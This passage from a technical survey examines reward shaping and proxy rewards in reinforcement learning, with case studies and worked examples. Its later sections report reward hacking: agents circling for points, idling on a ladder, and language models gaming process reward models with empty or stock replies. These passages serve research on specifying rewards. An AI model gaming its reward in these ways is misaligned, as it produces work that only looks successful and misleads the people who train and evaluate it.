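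None of the 20 runs with the progress bonus learned either task, and the trained agents circled in almost every episode. The bonus used the same straight-line distance as the potential that scored 0.90 in the wall room, so the failure there came from how the bonus rewarded distance. In the lava room, these agents died in only 8% of early episodes, the lowest rate of all, because circling on open floor is quite safe.

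### Where path distance didn't help

In the wall room with the larger view, the sparse reward already worked, and neither potential improved on it. With the smaller view, straight-line distance was significantly worse than the sparse reward alone (p = 0.002). Path distance had an even lower average because three of its ten runs never learned, while the other seven ended with success rates of 94% to 100%. These runs varied so much that the difference from the sparse reward was not statistically significant.

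The three failed agents looped until time ran out. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that they did so because a negative potential gives a small reward for waiting. In these runs, the total undiscounted reward was 2.5 to 2.8 for a failed episode and only 2.1 for a successful one. They tested this explanation by adding 1 to the potential, which turns the reward for waiting into a penalty, but in two of ten new runs the agent still never learned.

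The cause is still unknown, and two possible causes haven't been tested. The first is the *critic*, the part of PPO that estimates values. It has to learn values that depend on the agent's position in the whole room, which a five-by-five view may not reveal. The second is the training software, which rescales rewards during training and so changes the size of the shaping signal.

The experiment tests one algorithm on two small tasks, with one group of settings that the researchers didn't tune for each reward. It also doesn't separate the benefit of shaping from the benefit of extra information. An agent whose critic received the path distance directly might have done as well without shaping. The researchers also didn't compare path distance with methods that need no map, such as Sibling Rivalry.

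### Drones in clutter

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) found a starker contrast in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*. They used PPO to train simulated drones to fly through obstacles to a goal, with either straight-line distance or path distance in the reward. They tested the drones in eight unfamiliar scenes full of cylinders, frames and thin poles. Each figure below is the percentage of 400 flights that succeeded.

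| Training and safeguards | 3 m/s | 5 m/s | 7 m/s | 9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 51.75 | 35.00 | 21.25 | 0 |
| Path distance | 62.25 | 67.75 | 56.25 | 43.75 |
| Path distance and safety reward | 84.50 | 94.00 | 52.25 | 37.25 |
| Path distance, safety reward and safety filter | 88.75 | 100 | 75.00 | 47.50 |

The success rate with path distance is 10.5 percentage points higher than with straight-line distance at 3 m/s, and 43.75 points higher at 9 m/s. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures of straight-line distance to its short-sightedness and mention U-shaped traps, but the success rates don't distinguish drones that got stuck from drones that crashed. A drone flying at 9 m/s has little time to correct a bad heading, so some of the advantage may come from turning earlier rather than from escaping traps.

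The reward also differs from the one in the MiniGrid study. At every step, the drone is rewarded for the reduction in path distance, with a cap on the size of the reward or penalty. Like the plain difference in distance, this reward lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping. The effect has the same direction in both studies, but their results can't be combined into one estimate of its size.

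Zhang and colleagues computed path distances from a full map of each training scene. In the tests, the drone had only its depth camera and other sensors, so it could still fly into a dead end. It failed more often at 3 m/s than at 5 m/s. The researchers suggest that a slow drone spends longer near awkward obstacles and is more likely to get stuck. Their flights with a real drone used the complete system with all its safeguards, so they did not compare straight-line distance with path distance outside simulation.

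Training doesn't always require a full map either. The drone in *ScanDreamer* (2026) builds its own map as it flies, and the reward uses path distance on that map. If the drone discovers a wall across its route, the estimated distance jumps and the drone receives a penalty for that step. Flying into a dead end and back out therefore earns no net reward, although the drone is still rewarded for approaching the wall until it sees it.

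Path distance can also account for clearance from obstacles. *Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner* (2026) describes a drone planner whose straight-line goal cost pulled routes into large obstacles, while its safety cost closed off the gaps between them. The modified planner instead uses the shortest travel time to the goal, assuming a lower speed near obstacles. A narrow gap then adds travel time but stays open, which avoids the conflict between attraction to the goal and repulsion from obstacles that Koren and Borenstein found at doorways.

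### Learning distances from the agent's own attempts

Without a map, the agent can estimate path distance from how long its journeys take. Hlynsson and Wiskott's method trains a neural network on episodes from an agent that acts at random, to predict the discounted reward. A state $m$ steps before the goal gets the target $\gamma^m$, up to 64 steps in one version. The network's prediction serves as the potential.

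Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, keep updating the distance as the agent improves. They define the *dynamical distance* between two states as the average number of steps the current policy takes from one to the other, counting only episodes in which it visits both. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The agent runs an episode with its current policy and stores the states it visits.
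2. A neural network learns to predict how many steps separate pairs of states from the same recent episode.
3. A person or a fixed rule chooses a goal from the states the agent has recently reached.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, with the negative of the predicted distance to that goal as the reward at every step.

In the 7×7 grid, an agent that wanders at random takes far more than 8 steps on average to get from (3,4) to the goal. The average time from a cell is 1 plus the mean of the average times from the cells where the next step can end, so at least one neighbouring cell must have a lower average time. If the estimates are exact and episodes are long enough, even a random walker's distances therefore contain no trap. As the policy improves, these average times shrink towards the path distance.

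Real episodes are limited in length, so the slowest journeys never enter the data and the network underestimates long distances. Hartikainen and colleagues didn't find this a major limitation in practice. The average also leaves out failures, which is a more serious problem. Suppose one route takes two steps when it works but often ends in a dead end with no way back, while another takes three steps and always works. The risky route has a distance of 2 however rarely it succeeds, so an agent that minimises distance will choose it.

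For this reason, they have the agent minimise the sum of distances over the whole episode, which penalises it for time spent far from the goal. They prove that if actions have predictable results and the process converges, the final policy takes the shortest path. In a simulated task where a robot hand turns a valve, this version worked and greedy minimisation failed. That simulation has no randomness, so the risk of failure can't explain the difference, and the researchers say they don't fully understand it.

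In an S-shaped maze, the learned distances followed the walls closely. The method also took eight hours to teach a real robot hand to turn a valve by 180 degrees, using small camera images and a person who picked the image closest to the desired result ten times. Straight-line distance between two such images would have been nearly meaningless.

However, the choice of intermediate goals can bring back the original problem. In the divided room, a person who always picked the position nearest the final goal in a straight line would keep sending the agent to the wall, and the agent would use the learned distance to get there efficiently.

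### Coordinates that respect walls

Another approach learns new coordinates for every state, so that states the agent can easily move between are close together. Straight-line distance in these coordinates stands in for path distance. *The Laplacian in RL* (2018) tested this in three grid worlds. In a single open room, both ordinary straight-line distance and the learned distance sped up learning. In a two-room layout and a hard maze, the learned distance, mixed with the sparse reward, did significantly better than all the alternatives.

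The coordinates come from the *graph Laplacian*, a matrix that records which states are one move apart. Each of its eigenvectors assigns a number to every state, and those with the smallest eigenvalues vary most gradually from one state to the next. In a room divided by a wall, the most gradual eigenvector typically has low values on one side and high values on the other.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the original coordinates are reliable only locally. They keep neighbouring states together, but can place a state further from the goal than another that needs more steps. Along some routes to the goal, the supposed distance even went up. The remedy is to divide each coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue:

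$$\phi(s) = \left(\frac{v_2[s]}{\sqrt{\lambda_2}},\; \frac{v_3[s]}{\sqrt{\lambda_3}},\; \dots\right)$$

Here $v_i[s]$ is the number that eigenvector $i$ assigns to state $s$, and $\lambda_i$ is its eigenvalue. The first eigenvector has the same value in every state, so the formula omits it. Small eigenvalues now give large coordinates, which increases the distance between the two sides of the wall. With all the coordinates included, the squared distance between two states is proportional to the *commute time*, the average number of steps a random walker takes to go from one to the other and back.

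In two grid worlds and two continuous mazes, Wang and colleagues used the negative distance as half of the reward and a penalty of 1 per step as the other half. With the rescaled coordinates, agents reached the same performance as with the original ones in fewer than half the steps, and they also did much better than with straight-line distance. Commute time differs from path distance, though, because a random walker seldom finds a narrow passage, so a route through one has a longer commute time than an equally long route across open floor.

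Newer methods try to learn the length of the shortest path itself by learning a *quasimetric*, a distance that can differ between the outward and return journeys but obeys the triangle inequality, so going from A to C is never longer than going from A to B and then from B to C. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) explains that the length of the shortest path is a quasimetric if actions have predictable results and each step counts as 1.

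*VLD* (2025), which applies the idea to navigation from camera images, describes a simple way to train such a distance. The training pushes random pairs of states as far apart as possible, up to a maximum, while keeping consecutive observations at most one step apart. In the 7×7 grid, it would push (3,4) and the goal apart until their distance reached 8, the most the triangle inequality allows when a chain of eight single steps connects them. The data must contain those eight steps, but they can come from different episodes.

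An agent can learn a route from data in which no episode completes it. If some episodes go from the trap to the opening and others go from the opening to the goal, the triangle inequality puts an upper limit on the distance for the whole route. A method that only imitates the timing of past journeys cannot do this. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction for contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell states that follow each other in the data from unrelated ones. Contrastive learning recovers the distances between states under the behaviour in the data, not under the best behaviour. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) combines the two approaches. It first estimates distances from whole journeys, then uses the triangle inequality and a related constraint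 to bring them closer to the shortest distances.

### Joining short distances by search

Learned distances, too, are often valid only in small regions. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) measured how well distance in a learned representation ranks states by the true number of steps to the goal. In a medium-sized point maze, the rank correlation was 0.82 for nearby goals and 0.27 across the full range, which was six times as long. In a test with two rooms and a doorway at the bottom, every representation wrongly placed much of the left-hand room close to a goal in the right-hand room, as straight-line distance would.

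One remedy is to use a learned distance only where it is accurate and plan longer routes with a search algorithm. *Semi-parametric Topological Memory for Navigation* (2018) builds a graph of places the agent saw while exploring and links those that a network classifies as close. The agent finds the shortest route through the graph and heads for the furthest point on it that it can still reach with confidence. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (2019) also searches a graph of visited states and uses a learned distance to decide how to connect them.

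In the 7×7 grid, suppose the agent trusts straight-line distances of up to 2. It can get from (3,4) to the goal through (3,2), (5,2) and (7,2), using four links of length 2. Straight-line distance is correct for every link, and their sum of 8 is the true path distance. But (3,4) and (5,4) are also 2 apart in a straight line, with the wall between them. If the graph includes that link, the search will return a route of length 4 through the wall. Each link must therefore be short and have a straight-line distance that matches its path distance, because a single false link can spoil every plan that uses it.

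*Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls such links "wormholes". A strict limit on link length can leave the graph in disconnected pieces, so the method instead penalizes long links and uses them only if no chain of short ones exists. The measurements support this preference. Among groups of three states that were all close together, violations of the triangle inequality averaged at most 3.1 steps, compared with more than 570 for all groups. However, penalizing length wouldn't remove the false link in the grid, which is as short as the true ones.

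*ChronoForest* (2026) uses learned distances only to judge local progress, because they become less reliable over longer journeys. To confirm that distant points are connected, it searches from both ends. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that long-range value estimates are unreliable when actions have uncertain results, and replaces each with a sum of short-range estimates between landmarks. It then chooses waypoints with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths.

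Searching a graph while acting takes memory and time. *One-4-All* (2023) instead trains a network beforehand to predict shortest-path lengths in the graph from pairs of images. The agent then doesn't have to store or search the graph, but any false links in the graph will still affect what the network learns.

### Rewards at the opening

A designer who knows where the opening is can reward the agent for reaching it, without measuring any other distance. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much computation such waypoints save in *value iteration*, which repeatedly updates every state's value from the values of its neighbours. If the only reward is at the goal, its effect spreads one step per update, so the start gets a useful value only after as many updates as the shortest route has steps.

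If every route has to pass the same waypoints in the same order, and each waypoint gives its reward only once, the number of updates falls to the length of the longest stretch between rewards. In one example, it falls from 8 to 3. In the 7×7 grid, an agent starting at (1,7) is 13 steps from the goal. With a reward at the opening, 8 steps from the start and 5 from the goal, 8 updates are enough, and the agent still finds the shortest path.

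Their experiments with Q-learning show a similar benefit. In a maze with a single route, all 100 trained agents reached the goal after 36 training episodes with intermediate rewards, compared with 10 of 100 without them. In a larger maze with locked doors, all 100 agents reached the goal after 80 episodes when they were rewarded for picking up keys and opening doors, compared with 10 without those rewards.

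Each waypoint must give its reward only once. Zhai and colleagues give an example in which an agent can collect a reward of 100 repeatedly at a waypoint but a reward of 10 only once at the goal, so it stays at the waypoint forever. The same problem appeared when they trained agents to play Pacman. An agent rewarded for each food pellet, which it can eat only once, won 98.4% of games after 2,500 training episodes. An agent also rewarded for surviving each step won only 12.9%, because it concentrated on dodging the ghost.

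When more than one route leads to the goal, waypoints can also lead the agent to take a longer one. In a maze with four doors, the shortest route took 12 steps and offered few rewards for keys and doors, while a 24-step route offered more. The agents settled on the long route when the reward at the goal was 10, but averaged 12.2 steps when it was 1,000. The designer therefore has to balance the waypoint rewards against the goal reward, and the right balance depends on the lengths of the routes.

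In the grid, a potential can use the same knowledge without either problem. On the near side of the wall, the potential is minus the sum of the straight-line distance to the opening and the 3.6 from there to the goal. On the far side, it is minus the straight-line distance to the goal. A greedy agent now succeeds from all 21 near-side cells. Because this is potential-based shaping, the agent can't gain extra reward by visiting the opening repeatedly, and the best policy stays the same. Beyond what plain straight-line distance requires, the designer needs the opening's coordinates and has to know which side of the wall the agent is on.

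An algorithm can sometimes find the waypoint itself. *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2023) trains one agent to do the task and another to decide where to give it extra rewards. The second agent loses a fixed amount of reward each time it switches the extra rewards on, so it learns to do so only where they help. It also gets a bonus when the first agent visits unfamiliar places. In a maze of two rooms joined by a gateway, the second agent learned to place rewards at the gateway, and the first agent solved the maze while the comparison methods failed. Mguni and colleagues designed the extra rewards to leave the best policy unchanged, but the designer has to tune the switching penalty for each task.

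The benefits of a better-informed reward may be smaller outside mazes. Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*, used PPO to train agents on nine kinds of planning problem from an international competition, such as moving blocks and transporting goods. The agents solved 41.6% of problems with a potential based on estimates of the remaining cost, 40.4% with a reward only at the end, and 39.5% with a reward for each change in the number of completed subgoals. The potential also often led to much longer solutions than the subgoal reward did.

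## Other proxies that hold in one region and fail in another

An agent that can collect the same waypoint reward repeatedly may stay at the waypoint and never go on to the goal. The reward is locally valid even though it doesn't involve distance, because it encourages the right behaviour until the agent reaches the waypoint and the wrong behaviour afterwards. The same pattern occurs in video games, robotics and language model training.

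### A boat race and a toy brick

The aim of the video game CoastRunners is to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play for points.

The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. This holds for a boat that follows the course, since it passes more targets the further it gets. But the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, timing its turns to hit each one as it came back. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

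Circling earned more than completing the course normally, so this was reward hacking, as with the agent that rode its bicycle in circles.

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on a second one within 7.5 seconds, and designed shaping rewards to guide it. AI safety researchers often cite a failure from this work, in which a reward for the height of the brick's underside led the arm to flip the brick over.

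While the brick is upright, its underside rises only if the arm lifts or tilts it. Turning the brick upside down puts the underside about one brick's height above the table, roughly where it would be if the brick sat on top of the other one. If the reward depends only on reaching this height, flipping earns as much as stacking and is much easier, so the reward is flawed. If the reward keeps increasing with height, lifting the brick earns more than flipping it, and an arm that only flips has also settled in a local optimum.

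### Stuck at the top of a ladder

An agent can also get stuck at a place that every successful player has to pass, unlike the lagoon, which was a detour from the racecourse. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes agents trained on a reward that a neural network had learned from people's demonstrations and their choices between short clips of play. One agent climbed to the top rung of the ladder and stayed there.

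The human judge tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This preference helps while the agent is at the bottom of the ladder, because the top is on the way to the key. At the top, the agent can keep collecting the learned reward without doing anything else. The researchers found persistent reward hacking only when they stopped collecting new human feedback during training. With continuing feedback, people could penalize the agent for standing on the ladder.

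*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses the ladder as an example of a general problem. The paper distinguishes terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want because they lead to something else. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like the taste of vegetables or may only want to be healthy. If they only want to be healthy, an assistant that concludes they like the taste will serve more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

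In reinforcement learning terms, the top of the ladder has a high value but no reward. A proxy that treats some of this value as reward gives the agent a reason to stay there. Marklund and colleagues describe similar behaviour in another game, Private Eye, where the agent moved left and right below a window instead of jumping up to catch the suspect inside.

### A small error that ruins the best policy

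Marklund and colleagues built a three-state example to show how little value has to leak into the reward. The agent starts in a common state with reward 0. If it chooses to move, it reaches an intermediate state, with reward −1, with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise stays where it is. From the intermediate state, it can stay or move to the goal, which has a large reward $M$ and sends it back to the common state. The true objective is the long-run average reward per step.

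Suppose $M$ is 100 and $\epsilon$ is 0.02. An agent that always moves spends 50 steps on average in the common state, then one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. Each cycle therefore takes 52 steps on average and earns 99. Suppose also that the proxy differs from the true reward only in the intermediate state, where it gives 5 instead of −1.

| Policy | Time in intermediate state | Time at goal | Average true reward | Average proxy reward |
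|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always move | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.90 | 2.02 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | 100% | 0 | −1 | 5 |

Staying in the intermediate state forever is the best policy under the proxy, but it has the lowest average true reward of any policy. The proxy reward is still much higher at the goal (100) than in the intermediate state (5). But no policy can spend even 2% of its time at the goal, while the agent can spend all its time in the intermediate state.

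More generally, an agent that maximises the proxy $\hat r$ stays in the intermediate state if that state has a higher proxy reward than the common state and

$$\hat r(\text{intermediate}) > \frac{\hat r(\text{common}) + \epsilon\,\hat r(\text{goal})}{1+\epsilon}$$

With the numbers above, the threshold is 1.96, so the agent still follows the best policy at a proxy reward of 1.9 but follows the worst at 2. Marklund and colleagues illustrate the problem with a proxy reward of $M/20$. Under this condition, such a reward does harm only if $\epsilon$ is below 1/19.

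They also define precisely what it means to mix value into a reward. Up to a change of scale and an added constant, the proxy is

$$(1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $V_*$ is the value under the best policy, and $\beta$ is the share of value in the mixture. Because the agent never stops, value here means the total reward above the long-run average that the agent can expect from a state. If the common state has value 0, the intermediate state has a value of 95.2 and the goal 98.1, so the two are almost equal. A share of just over 3% is then enough to keep the agent in the intermediate state.

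Their main theorem is that any fixed share $\beta$ of value, however small, leads to the worst policy if the goal's reward $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. The proof uses $\epsilon < \beta/3$ and $M > 9/\beta^2$, which for a share of 10% means $\epsilon$ below 1/30 and $M$ above 900. These bounds are cautious, since the example fails at a share of about 3% with a goal reward of 100.

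### When the problem arises

According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is sensitive to this error if it has two properties:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

Changing either property in the example reduces or removes the danger. If $\epsilon$ were 0.5, a cycle would take only four steps, and the proxy reward in the intermediate state would have to exceed 33 to keep the agent there. If the agent had to leave the intermediate state after one step, extra reward there would do no harm, because the agent could collect it only on the way to the goal.

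In the version of Montezuma's Revenge the researchers used, completing the level ends the game, so the agent can't return to the goal, but it can stand on the ladder indefinitely. The same two properties hold in the 7×7 grid when the reward is 10 minus the distance, so the agent gets more reward by waiting beside the goal than by finishing.

Using the value function as the potential in potential-based shaping would avoid this harm, because the agent could not keep collecting reward at the top of the ladder.

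Value can get into a learned reward through people's choices. The usual way to learn a reward from choices between clips assumes that people prefer the clip with more reward in it. Marklund and colleagues instead consider a person who also weighs what is likely to happen after the clip ends. Suppose two clips start in the same state, last one step and end in different states. Both have the same reward in the starting state, so the person's choice depends only on the values of the end states. But the learning algorithm attributes the preference to the rewards of those states.

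If unlimited comparisons of this kind link all the states, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example with $\epsilon = 0.02$, the agent then stays in the intermediate state whenever the goal's true reward is above about 1.02. Longer clips contain more of the true reward, so the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value, but even a small share of value may cause the failure.

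The theorem applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures in more complex environments, but acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their exact definition of a mixture. One of their hypothetical cases is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. A reward learned from therapists' transcripts might favour getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute, which is a useful early exercise. Since a cured patient stops coming, the system could earn more reward by repeating short exercises than by building up to longer ones. A provider would probably notice and correct this, but another intermediate goal could then cause the same problem.

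### Scoring each step of a solution

Language models usually solve mathematical problems in several written steps. A *process reward model* scores each step, which gives the language model more feedback than checking only the final answer. These scores serve a similar purpose to partial credit for following one of two instructions, and they carry a similar risk of leaving the model stuck.

Such scores can be a good guide to ordinary solutions. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested their process reward model on 1,024 answers per problem from a language model that had not trained on the reward model's scores. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a single answer was correct 42.4% of the time. Choosing the answer with the best step scores raised accuracy to 62.6%, compared with 57.4% for choosing the most common answer.

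The scores were much less reliable as a training reward. When Cheng and colleagues trained a language model to maximise the sum of its step scores, training collapsed by training step 25. By training step 80, the model's average result on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. In one training example, the first three steps of the model's answer planned the solution and the next six carried out the plan with mistakes. The planning steps got good scores and the incorrect steps got bad ones, so maximising the sum encouraged the model to plan without solving the problem.

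Planning helps when a solution follows, but summing the step rewards gives credit for planning even when no solution follows. Cheng and colleagues therefore replaced the sum with the minimum, so that a solution is scored by its worst step. This is almost the reverse of the max-reward method for navigation, which counts only the best moment of an episode. Each method fits its task, since an agent has to reach the goal only once, while one wrong step can invalidate a whole proof.

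Training with the minimum was stable for 200 steps and raised the average test score to 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 from training on checked final answers. But around step 270, the step scores rose while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The model had started to produce irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." or nothing. The process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening doesn't depend on whether a solution follows. This collapse happened in every experiment that relied on step scores alone. Checking the final answer for about a tenth of the problems kept training stable in the main experiment and raised the average test score to 53.3.

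In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found similar failures with two publicly available process reward models. They trained a small language model on problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. With one reward model, the average reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the other, the reward reached its maximum of 1 within 100 training steps and accuracy dropped to zero, because the language model had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

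A perfect planner might write the same sentence, because it contains no error for that reward model to penalise. This is reward hacking, not a failure to find a better-scoring solution. The first reward model is a less clear case. Training raised the average reward from 0.25 to 0.64, but it fell to 0.47 when the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. They attribute 43% of the gain to style. The rest survived rewording, but that doesn't mean the reasoning was correct. The problems were also very hard for such a small model, so its low accuracy is less informative than the fact that reward rose sharply without a matching rise in accuracy.

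How a designer combines the scores also affects what the model learns. In *ScalePRM* (2025), rewards that included an average step score led models to write more and more steps, while another scheme led them to put the whole solution into a single step. Both changes can raise the reward without improving the mathematics.

### Reward models far from their data

Many developers train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers from an initial language model, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. The reward model is the proxy, and the initial language model is the *reference policy*, whose behaviour the proxy was based on. As training changes the language model, its answers become less like those that people compared.

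Early in training with a reward model, a higher score usually means a better answer. If training continues long enough, the score may keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which researchers call *overoptimisation*. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A language model can exploit this by apologising more often, even when no apology is needed.

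*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) demonstrates the problem in a task small enough to plot. Each action is a point in a square, and the true reward is a bumpy surface above it. A very small neural network learned the reward from actions near the centre, where the initial policy acted. It ranked pairs of these actions accurately, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved away. The policy's true reward rose at first and then declined.

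More data from the initial policy would not necessarily have helped, because the network was too simple to match the whole surface and fitted the area with the most data at the expense of the rest. Ackermann and colleagues show that this can keep the policy from becoming optimal even with unlimited data and training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise notes that, for language models, a good fit to the original comparisons doesn't guarantee reliable scores for the answers that optimisation favours.

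Ackermann and colleagues then repeatedly refitted the reward model, giving more weight to comparisons that resembled the current policy's behaviour. In the small task, the resulting policy was close to optimal. In a summarisation task, a larger reward model, used in place of human judges, scored the language model's summary above a reference summary 73.6% of the time, up from 62.9% with standard training.

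This improvement is only partial evidence that the old reward model had become inaccurate, because the new method also relaxed a penalty. Standard training penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point, while the new method measures this movement from the latest stage of training. In a separate set of single runs, the standard method won 59.6% of comparisons, the changed penalty alone 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%. Changing the penalty, without refitting the reward model, therefore produced about two-thirds of the gain in those runs.

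How well a proxy works can depend on the kind of question as well as the kind of answer. Shang and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on prompts from the training task predicted its usefulness much better than its accuracy on a general benchmark did. Benchmark accuracy was negatively correlated with usefulness, so a designer who picked the reward model with the highest benchmark accuracy could have chosen poorly.

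Some learned rewards stay reliable during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems with a much larger model as the judge. The judge estimated the probability that each answer was correct without seeing the reference answer. After 100 training steps, accuracy on a standard test had risen from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost exactly the same gain as from training with the reference answers. A random reward produced no significant gain. The researchers found no sign of reward hacking, and the judge's probabilities remained fairly accurate.

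The judge was less reliable on hard problems. In a run using only problems the language model usually failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were correct. Training on these problems still helped, but possibly less than training on the reference answers. The judge was the company's own model. The runs were also short, and Cheng and colleagues' training with the minimum score had looked stable at step 100 too, although their setup was different.

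### A correct reward and the wrong goal

In all these cases, the agent got a high reward for the wrong behaviour. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that is correct everywhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) calls this *goal misgeneralisation*. In a new environment, the agent competently pursues something other than what the reward specifies, so it gets little reward.

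Researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a game that rewards only reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Going right had been a perfect proxy for reaching the coin in training, and the agent had learned it even though it was not part of the reward.

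*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists goal misgeneralisation among the terms researchers use for reward hacking or closely related ideas. Distinguishing goal misgeneralisation from reward hacking is useful because they need different fixes. The CoastRunners agent earned a high score by circling the lagoon, so more training would have reinforced that behaviour. Running past the coin earned nothing, so training with the coin in different places could correct it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

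Another of their games shows that an agent can pursue a means as an end even when only the end is rewarded. The agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. It gets a reward only for opening a chest, whereas the agent on the ladder got one for the intermediate step. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

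The two problems can also occur together. A reward model may learn from correct human choices and still generalise badly to unfamiliar answers. Any language model trained on its scores then has a wrong reward.

Language models can also learn behaviour that works only in the training setting. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a model that could answer as one of two characters, Alice or Bob. Researchers trained it on one of two versions of a question set. Accuracy improved on that version and fell to 0% on the other, while the probability that the model answered as Bob approached 1. The researchers concluded that training had selected one way of answering without removing the model's ability to answer the questions. They designed the experiment to produce this failure, so the result doesn't indicate how often it occurs in ordinary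 training.

Straight-line distance itself can become part of what an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained several networks to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. For one network, the cheese was always in a five-by-five area in the top right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed towards the top right.

Other researchers later examined that network's choices in 8,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top right separated at some point. The network could see the whole maze, and its reward depended only on reaching the cheese. The mouse was less likely to go to the cheese if the route from the fork was longer, which discounting could explain. It was also less likely to go if the cheese was further away in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the length of the route, though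 straight-line distance should not matter to an agent with that reward.

Their statistical model used these two distances and two measures of closeness to the top right. In 2,000 new mazes, it was 83% accurate at predicting whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 69% for always predicting that it would. The four measures overlap, and one had the opposite effect from what the researchers expected, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

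## When optimisation carries an agent out of the region where its proxy holds

When the CoastRunners agent found the lagoon, it began spending its time there, although the scoring rules stayed the same. Theories of proxy failure describe this shift in terms of *occupancy*, which is how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there.

### The same proxy in two regions

Suppose an environment has two regions, A and B. In each region, half the states are good, with a true reward of +1, and half are bad, with a true reward of −1. The proxy equals the true reward in A and its negative in B. The designer checks the proxy with a reference policy that spends 95% of its time in A and visits good and bad states equally often.

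The two rewards agree on 95% of visits and disagree on 5%, so their correlation is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. For a policy that spends 95% of its time in B, the correlation is −0.9, although only the occupancy has changed.

An agent that maximises this proxy can earn +1 at every step by staying either in the good states of A, where the true reward is also +1, or in the bad states of B, where the true reward is −1. If the proxy were even slightly higher in B, a perfect planner would go there. The reference policy spent only 5% of its time in B, but that doesn't limit the harm, because the trained agent's own policy determines how much time it spends there. The greedy agent in the 7×7 grid makes a similar shift when it settles at (3,4).

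### When a proxy is safe everywhere

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a proxy can be safe wherever the agent goes. They call a pair of rewards *hackable* if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite order. If $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards, this means that there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

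$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

An unhackable proxy may give the same return to two policies with different true returns, but a change of policy that increases the proxy return can never reduce the true return.

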